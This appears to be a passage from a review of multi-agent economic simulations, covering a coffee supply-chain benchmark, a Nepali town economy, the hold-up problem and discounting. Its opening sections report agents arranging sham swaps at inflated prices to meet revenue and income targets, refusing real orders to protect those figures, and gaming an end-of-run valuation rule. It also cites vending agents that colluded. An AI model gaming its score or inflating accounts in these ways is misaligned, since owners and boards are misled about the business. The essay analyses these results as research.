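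Astra proposed a swap on the first day. Each roaster would sell the other its opening stock of 30 kilograms at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price, with payment due after 90 days. Each would record $30,000 of revenue and still have 30 kilograms of coffee.

Sonnet had the same target but declined the trade, objecting that the revenue would have "no real economic substance". Other rivals usually accepted. The researchers also tried a target of $8,000 in net income. The table shows how many times out of three runs the roasters made such a trade.

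| Rival roaster | Revenue target | Income target, stock kept at purchase price | Income target, stock revalued at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme for net income exploited the delay between recording a sale, which a firm does as soon as it delivers the goods, and recording the cost of a purchase, which it does only when it uses or resells what it bought. In one run, two Astra agents each sold the other a kilogram of green coffee for $12,000. Each kilogram had cost about $7, so each firm recorded a profit of nearly $12,000 and listed the kilogram it had bought as stock worth $12,000. The trade created nothing, but adding up the firms' incomes, as in the earlier table, would show a gain of almost $24,000 for the group.

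The trade also harmed real business. One of the Astra agents realised that roasting would turn its $12,000 kilogram of beans into an expense, because the simulation uses up the oldest beans first. So it turned down both retailers' orders for roasted coffee on two consecutive days.

Revaluing stock at recent market prices when the run ended made these trades mostly pointless, and they became rare. The two Astra agents instead stopped selling specialty coffee to retailers near the end, so that no recent sales would lower its valuation, and sold it to each other at the highest price the rule accepted.

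Adding one sentence eliminated the inflated trades, which had occurred in all three runs. The sentence either warned that an auditor would review all transactions or stated that such trades are fraud. The agents then tried to reach the target by selling real coffee below cost, but they fell short, taking in about $17,000 and losing between $2,000 and $4,000. In *Institutional AI*, by contrast, a written prohibition made no reliable difference to price-fixing. The models and the offence both differed, so it's hard to know which difference explains the contrast.

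The prompt practically invited this behaviour, Astra was open with its rival about the purpose of the trades, and the simulation's rules counted the revenue. But a board that read the accounts would have badly misjudged the business, and real accounting standards might not allow the firms to record such sales. Each count covers only three runs, and even Sonnet's refusal in all nine of its runs is consistent with it agreeing up to 34% of the time.

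The two roasters cooperated well, in the sense that they found a deal, agreed on terms and kept to them, but their owners were not part of the agreement. A test with one agent and a scripted market would have missed the scheme, because it needs a partner. A partner who refused was also the best protection the experiment found without changing the rules or the prompt, and such a test would have missed that too.

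### A town where money stopped moving

Supply chains move goods, but a whole economy also has to move money from customers to firms, from firms to workers, and from workers back to other firms. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) tested this with 100 agents in a simulation of Lakeside, a tourist district of Pokhara in Nepal. The agents could work shifts, buy food and pay one another, and those that owned businesses could also set prices and pay wages. The town had 762 businesses, and the software tracked every rupee. The main runs lasted two simulated weeks and used a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model.

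In the first experiment, the researchers raised the number of tourists arriving per hour from 0.5 to 6. Average business revenue rose by a factor of 4.62, because 1.50 times as many businesses made sales and each of them took in about 3.07 times as much. Total wages rose by a factor of only 1.03, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so wages fell from 90% of revenue to 20%. Owners changed the prices of only 0.3% of the 3,981 items on their menus.

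Owners in a real tourist town would probably raise prices or hire more staff if business more than quadrupled. The agents could change prices but tried to only about 18 times per run, out of 28,000 actions. Regmi and colleagues note that the starting menus were sticky by design, and they don't conclude that the agents were irrational. An agent given a long list of possible actions and a working menu may never consider whether the menu is out of date. A useful follow-up would remind owners of their sales and prices once a day.

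The second experiment gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 of the 100 agents, chosen at random. Thirteen days later, they still held 96.7% of it relative to the others, so little of the money could have become other agents' income. Their recorded spending rose by 200 rupees each, or 4% of the grant, which isn't distinguishable from zero. The researchers compare this with human households, which spend 20% to 50%. The comparison is a little unfair, since estimates for people often cover several months, but the gap is large.

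Replacing Qwen with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b changed every measured outcome, while removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect. The memory comparison used only six matched pairs of runs for each condition, so it could have missed a moderate effect. It's also possible that agents who seldom change prices or spend their savings have little use for memory. With both models, between 94% and 97% of invitations to talk failed, but the agents kept sending them.

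Regmi and colleagues supplied the shops, menus and jobs in advance, so their study can't show whether agents would begin to trade without them. It does show how much the length of a simulation can affect its conclusions. After two weeks, the agents' ranking by wealth had a correlation of 0.96 with their starting ranking, which would suggest that the rich stay rich. The correlation was 0.83 after 12 weeks and 0.75 after 26. The longer results from Pokhara come from four 12-week runs and a single 26-week run, so the speed of the change is uncertain, but every 12-week run showed more movement in the ranking than every two-week run. Market-Bench, where richer retailers could outbid poorer ones, ran for only six steps.

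## What current environments leave out of sequential economic settings

A longer simulation can only show effects that its designers built into it. Running Magentic Marketplace for a simulated year wouldn't reveal how bad reviews hurt a restaurant, because the tested version has no reviews. The table compares how one decision can affect later ones in six environments.

| | Welfare Diplomacy | Magentic Marketplace | Vending-Bench Arena | Agent Bazaar | Barter market | CoffeeBench |
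|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lasting state** | Centres, units, points | Messages and payments | Cash, stock | Cash, stock, reputations | Stock, trading records | Cash, stock, debts, regular customers |
| **Production** | Armies and fleets only | None | None (resale) | None (resale) | Each agent makes one good | Growing and roasting |
| **Delayed effects** | Captured centres pay in later years | None | Deliveries take time | Losses build up, reputations fall | Stock spoils | Production, shipping and payment take time |
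| **Repeat partners** | Same seven powers | Not in the tests | Same rivals all year | Same rival firms | Seven to nine neighbours | Same six firms |
| **Enforceable agreements** | None | Accepted offers | Not for prices | Completed sales | Only with contracts or mediation | Accepted offers |
| **Entry and exit** | No entry, but powers can lose everything | None in the tests | Not reported | Bankrupt firms leave, false sellers return under new names | Cheats enter, no exit reported | Bankrupt firms leave, no entry |
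| **Who counts in the score** | All seven players | Customers | Each seller separately | Mixed score for survival, profit, stable prices and fraud | Honest agents | One roaster |

CoffeeBench covers the most features and Magentic Marketplace the fewest, though the Magentic Marketplace column describes only what Bansal and colleagues tested, not everything their software allows. In the solo version of Vending-Bench, Andon Labs ends a run if the agent stops paying its fees, but it is unclear what happens to the other sellers when one stops paying in the Arena.

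Partners who meet repeatedly may still know little about each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that sellers in the Arena emailed one another under pseudonyms. They could remember who had broken a promise, but they couldn't tell which company's model they were dealing with. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) hides the names of used-car sellers, so buyers have to rely on reputation scores.

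### An investment that nobody makes

Suppose a supplier and a buyer can gain 6 by trading. If the supplier first spends 4 on a better machine, the gain from trade rises to 12. Either way, they split the gain equally.

| | Supplier | Buyer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No investment | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Investment, equal split | 6 − 4 = 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Investment with an advance contract | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The machine would raise the total payoff from 6 to 8, but it would lower the supplier's own payoff from 3 to 2, so the supplier doesn't buy it. Economists call this the hold-up problem. The supplier can't solve it by asking the buyer to repay the 4 afterwards. The 4 is already spent whether or not they trade, so the buyer can still insist on an equal split, and the supplier does better to accept 6 than to refuse and get nothing.

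If the supplier receives a share *s* of the gain, it invests only if 6*s* is at least 4, so it needs at least two-thirds. With half, it would reject any machine that produces the same gain but costs more than 3, even though any such machine that costs less than 6 would increase the total.

An advance contract can fix this. The buyer agrees to reimburse the supplier for the 4 and split the remaining 8 equally, so each gets 4 instead of the 3 they would get without the machine. However, somebody has to enforce the contract and check that the supplier bought the machine.

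If the supplier doesn't invest, a record of trades alone shows no problem. The two parties meet, agree and realise the entire available gain of 6, so measured efficiency is 100%. Measured against the 8 they could have reached if the supplier had invested, it is only 75%. Most of the efficiency measures in earlier sections leave out this kind of loss. In Magentic Marketplace, for example, the optimal rule is to pick the cheapest suitable restaurant among those that exist, so a market where no restaurant ever spent money on outdoor seating could still reach the optimum.

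CoffeeBench does include an investment decision. A roaster can pay $2,500 to raise its daily limit from 50 to 90 kilograms of green beans and get more storage. In the 24 main runs by Sugiura and colleagues, the models bought the upgrade only once. Declining it may well have been the right choice. If two roasters shared everything the farms could grow, each would receive about 38 kilograms a day on average, so the extra capacity would help mainly around the spring festival.

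If a roaster did need the capacity, it would face the same problem as the supplier in the example. Farmers would sell more beans and retailers more coffee, but the roaster alone would pay the $2,500. The six firms also couldn't sign the contract that solves the problem, because they can list only goods they already hold and their messages aren't binding. A retailer therefore can't commit on day 5 to buy coffee that the roaster will have on day 40.

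CoffeeBench fixes the farmers' daily limits, so they can't invest, and low prices can't reduce what they are able to grow later. This affects how we interpret Claude Sonnet 5.5's success at bargaining the farmers down. In a real supply chain, farmers who earn little this year may plant less next year, and the toughest buyer may then run short of beans.

An estimate of what agents could have produced helps show the gains they missed. Sugiura and colleagues calculate that a roaster could earn about $33,400 if both farms produced at full capacity, roughly twice what Sonnet earned. But they assume that farmers sell at cost, so a roaster could get closer to this figure by underpaying farmers as well as by producing more. They also didn't check whether consumers would buy all the coffee.

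### Credit, default and renegotiation

An investment costs money before it earns any. If the supplier in the example has only 2 in cash, it can't invest, even with a perfect contract, unless the buyer pays in advance or someone lends it the rest.

CoffeeBench has the most developed credit rules of the six environments. An overdue invoice grows by 0.1% a day. Once it is more than 30 days overdue, the software takes the money from the buyer's cash, and a buyer that can't pay goes bankrupt. Its suppliers lose what it owed them, which may leave them unable to pay their own bills.

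The length of the run limits how far this can spread. On the usual terms, a buyer has 30 days to pay and the software waits another 30 before it collects, so an invoice issued after day 28 never reaches forced collection in a 90-day run. The software partly corrects for this at the end of the run by reducing the value of debts that firms couldn't fully repay. If a firm owes $1,000 and has $600 in assets, its creditors lose 40% of what it owes them. The simulation has no banks, and Sugiura and colleagues acknowledge that they left out financing and complex contracts.

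Firms in Agent Bazaar cannot borrow, and a firm that runs out of cash leaves the market for good. Credit could make price wars there milder or worse. A firm that could borrow might survive a short price war and recover, or it might keep selling below cost with its lenders' money and fail with larger losses.

Contracts create another difficulty because the parties may want to change them. Suppose the advance contract promises the supplier 8 of the expected 12. After the supplier buys the machine, the buyer threatens to walk away unless they split the gain equally. If the threat works, the supplier ends up with 2, less than if it had never invested. A supplier that expects this won't invest.

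Refusing every change would also be a mistake. Suppose demand falls and the gain from the trade is only 5. The buyer would rather default than pay the promised 8, and the supplier would then lose its entire investment. Both do better if they split the 5. A good test would include both situations and measure whether the supplier resists the threat but accepts a lower payment when demand has fallen.

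None of the six environments tests this directly, but CoffeeBench could produce something similar because it lets buyers return goods up to 14 days after the invoice. A retailer could threaten to return roasted coffee, which keeps for only 21 days, unless the roaster resold it at a lower price. Sugiura and colleagues have published the full records of their runs, so researchers could search them for such threats.

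### Learning by both sides

The supplier and the buyer might learn to solve their problem without a contract. If the buyer gave the supplier 70% of the gain, the supplier would earn 8.4 − 4 = 4.4 by investing, compared with 4.2 if it didn't. The buyer would earn 3.6, more than the 3 it gets from an equal split without the machine. But the buyer has to discover that paying more is worthwhile, and the supplier has to learn that the better offer will last.

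Current tests rarely let both sides learn in this way. In the training by Karten and colleagues, only one side learned. In CoffeeBench, every firm can keep notes and adapt during a run, but the next run starts from scratch, with the same model in charge of the five other firms.

It makes sense to keep partners fixed, because if both agents change, it is hard to tell which one caused an improvement, and two sellers that learn together may learn to collude. But a test with fixed partners can't show whether an agent's good behaviour would survive once others had learned to exploit it. To test this, researchers could train both sides and measure everyone's welfare at regular intervals, since a good final result could follow a long period of losses.

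### Gains and losses outside the score

An investment can help both parties to a contract and still reduce welfare. Suppose the supplier's new machine takes business from a rival that would otherwise earn 3. Counting the rival, the total is 9 without the machine and 8 with it.

CoffeeBench's demand formula gives a rough idea of how much its results miss by leaving out consumers. Leaving aside regular customers and daily variation, if both retailers charge *p* dollars for a kilogram of ordinary roasted coffee, consumers buy 80(1 − *p*/30) kilograms a day. Using Sugiura and colleagues' estimate that growing and roasting a kilogram costs about $5.74, the daily gains before fixed costs are these:

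| Retail price | Kilograms sold | Gain to the six firms | Gain to consumers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | 48 | $300 | $432 | $732 |
| $18 | 32 | $392 | $192 | $584 |

Raising the price from $12 to $18 earns the firms another $92 a day and costs consumers $240. The retailers start at $18, almost exactly the price that maximises the firms' combined profit.

The "welfare" part of Agent Bazaar's Economic Alignment Score measures how often markets survive. Five firms that agreed to keep prices high would have few bankruptcies, steady prices and good profits, so they would do well on three of the score's four parts. The fourth covers fraud detection in the used-car market and wouldn't penalise them for overcharging.

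### Fixed horizons and discounting

At the end of a simulation, anything that would have paid off later becomes worthless unless the designers assign it a value. In CoffeeBench, for example, a roasting upgrade at full use would let a roaster sell about 34 more kilograms of ordinary coffee and earn about $315 more each day, assuming a wholesale price of $15. The upgrade would pay for itself in eight days, but one bought on day 80 would start working on day 83, with only seven days left. A roaster trying to maximize its score should therefore refuse it, even though a real machine would last for years.

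A retailer that keeps a product in stock for ten days in a row gains regular customers who buy 5 kilograms a day. On the last day, those customers also no longer affect its score, so it has no reason to keep them.

Discounting gives later rounds less weight. If *wₜ* is welfare in round *t*, discounted welfare is Σ δᵗ*wₜ*, where δ is between 0 and 1. The table shows the net value of an investment that lowers welfare by 4 now and raises it by 1 in every later round.

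| Later rounds counted | No discounting | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | −1.56 | −2.27 |
| 10 | 6 | 1.86 | −1.17 |
| Unlimited | No upper limit | 5 | −1 |

The investment is the same in every cell, but it looks wasteful when the run is short or discounting is heavy. Designers who choose a 90-day run therefore also determine which investments can look sensible.

Discounting can also hide a collapse in welfare. Suppose one market produces welfare of 10 in each of ten rounds, while another produces 19 in each of the first five rounds and 1 in each of the last five. Both total 100. With δ at 0.9 and full weight on the first round, the steady market scores 65 and the collapsing one 80.

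Researchers can estimate δ if it is the probability that the market continues for another round. But if it represents a preference for earlier gains, it is a value judgement, and harder to defend when the later losses fall on different people, such as those who inherit an empty lake.

Some environments score agents on an average over time instead of a final value. *EcoGym* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2026) has three businesses, each run by a single agent for up to a simulated year. In one, the agent manages a content platform and is scored on the platform's average number of daily users. This prevents an agent from scoring well by neglecting the platform for eleven months and attracting users only at the end. But if a platform with a steady number of users lost them all in the last month, the score would fall by only about a twelfth.

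*EcoGym* also has a vending business, which it scores by final net worth, including stock at its wholesale value and orders already paid for. An agent with $8,000 in cash and stock worth $2,000 wholesale would score $10,000, but only $8,000 in Vending-Bench, which counts just the bank balance. An agent in *EcoGym* therefore has less reason to sell off its stock in the last week.

A single final or average number can't show whether outcomes are getting better or worse. Ng and Shen report gains for every 50 rounds of their barter market. In the first 50 rounds, honest agents with a mediator gained 13% more than those who could only exchange messages. In the last 50, they gained 44% more. A short experiment would have missed most of this difference. But the number of cheats also grew over time, so the figures don't separate the effect of time from that of having more cheats.

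### Realism, control and cost

Adding all the missing features at once would be expensive. A 90-day CoffeeBench run costs $124 on average for its six agents, which is why Sugiura and colleagues ran each setting only three times. Judging by how much the results varied, a study would need around 43 runs per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Comparing two models in one role would therefore cost over $10,000.

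How well a model does also depends on its role, and finding this out requires paying for more runs. In shorter tests with five models, changing which model ran the other firms did not change the ranking of roasters. But Claude Opus 5.5, which ranked third as a roaster, did best as a farmer, and Astra did best as a retailer.

Lee and colleagues warn that excessive complexity also makes it hard to identify what caused a behaviour. If a CoffeeBench roaster doesn't buy the upgrade, it may have realised that other firms would take most of the gain, already had enough capacity, or overlooked the option.

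This is the best argument for simple games. Researchers could give a model the supplier's decision from the example, first with an equal split and then with three-quarters of the gain going to the supplier. A self-interested supplier should not invest under the equal split, where investing earns it 2 and not investing earns it 3. It should invest when it gets three-quarters, because investing then earns it 5 and not investing earns it 4.5. A model that makes the same choice in both versions isn't responding to the incentive. Researchers could then add the contract and repeat every version hundreds of times at little cost.

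Results from simple games can depend heavily on the wording of the story, as they did in GT-HarmBench. The designer also has to list the possible moves in advance, and a payoff table for two coffee roasters would probably not have included the inflated swaps that agents arranged in CoffeeBench. It makes sense to look for unexpected behaviour in a detailed environment and then use a small game to find out what causes it.

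Adding more detail to a simulation may still not convince a model that its customers are real. According to AI Engineer's (2026) summary of a talk by Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, this uncertainty led the company to let agents run real businesses, including a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. These businesses provide much better evidence of how agents treat real people. But nobody can repeat the same week at the café with a different model, and the agents could harm real customers.

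### Economic world models

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies*, propose a more ambitious kind of simulation called an economic world model. Households, firms, banks and regulators would form beliefs and make decisions, and prices and output would follow from those decisions. At each step, the model updates several things in order:

1. Each agent revises its beliefs.
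2. It chooses an action.
3. Its own cash, stock, contracts and debts change.
4. The market produces new prices and quantities.
5. The rules themselves may change.

Such a model can represent most of what the investment example requires. The machine and the contract would be part of the supplier's state, its fear of a broken promise would be one of its beliefs, and the court that enforces the contract would be one of the rules. If suppliers kept losing money on broken contracts, the agents could change the rules.

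Han and colleagues describe six levels of development, from lowest to highest: agents that follow fixed rules, adaptive agents, LLM agents, agents that keep evolving, institutions that change, and models that researchers regularly compare with real economic data. Their survey finds that most existing systems are at the lower levels. The six environments in the table fit this description, since their agents mostly work within rules that the designers set.

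Cost is an obvious obstacle. An illustrative program in the paper sets up an economy with 1,000 households, 20 firms and 5 banks. A single 90-day run would cost about $21,000 if each agent cost as much as the average CoffeeBench agent, and still around $2,000 with the cheapest model tested in CoffeeBench. Han and colleagues also allow for simpler agents that don't use language models. These would reduce the cost considerably but might not negotiate or make promises realistically.

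They also suggest repeatedly training agents inside the model and adding the improved agents to it. This could make the simulated economy more realistic, but agents might also adapt to the model's errors and reinforce them. Regular comparison with real data is supposed to prevent this.

But real data has the same gap as the simulated trades. If suppliers rarely invest because buyers would take most of the gain, the records contain many ordinary trades and few of the investments that a better contract would have made possible. A model could match those records closely and still be wrong about what a better contract would do. A stronger test would have the model predict the effects of a real change in contract law before it happens, then compare the prediction with what suppliers build.
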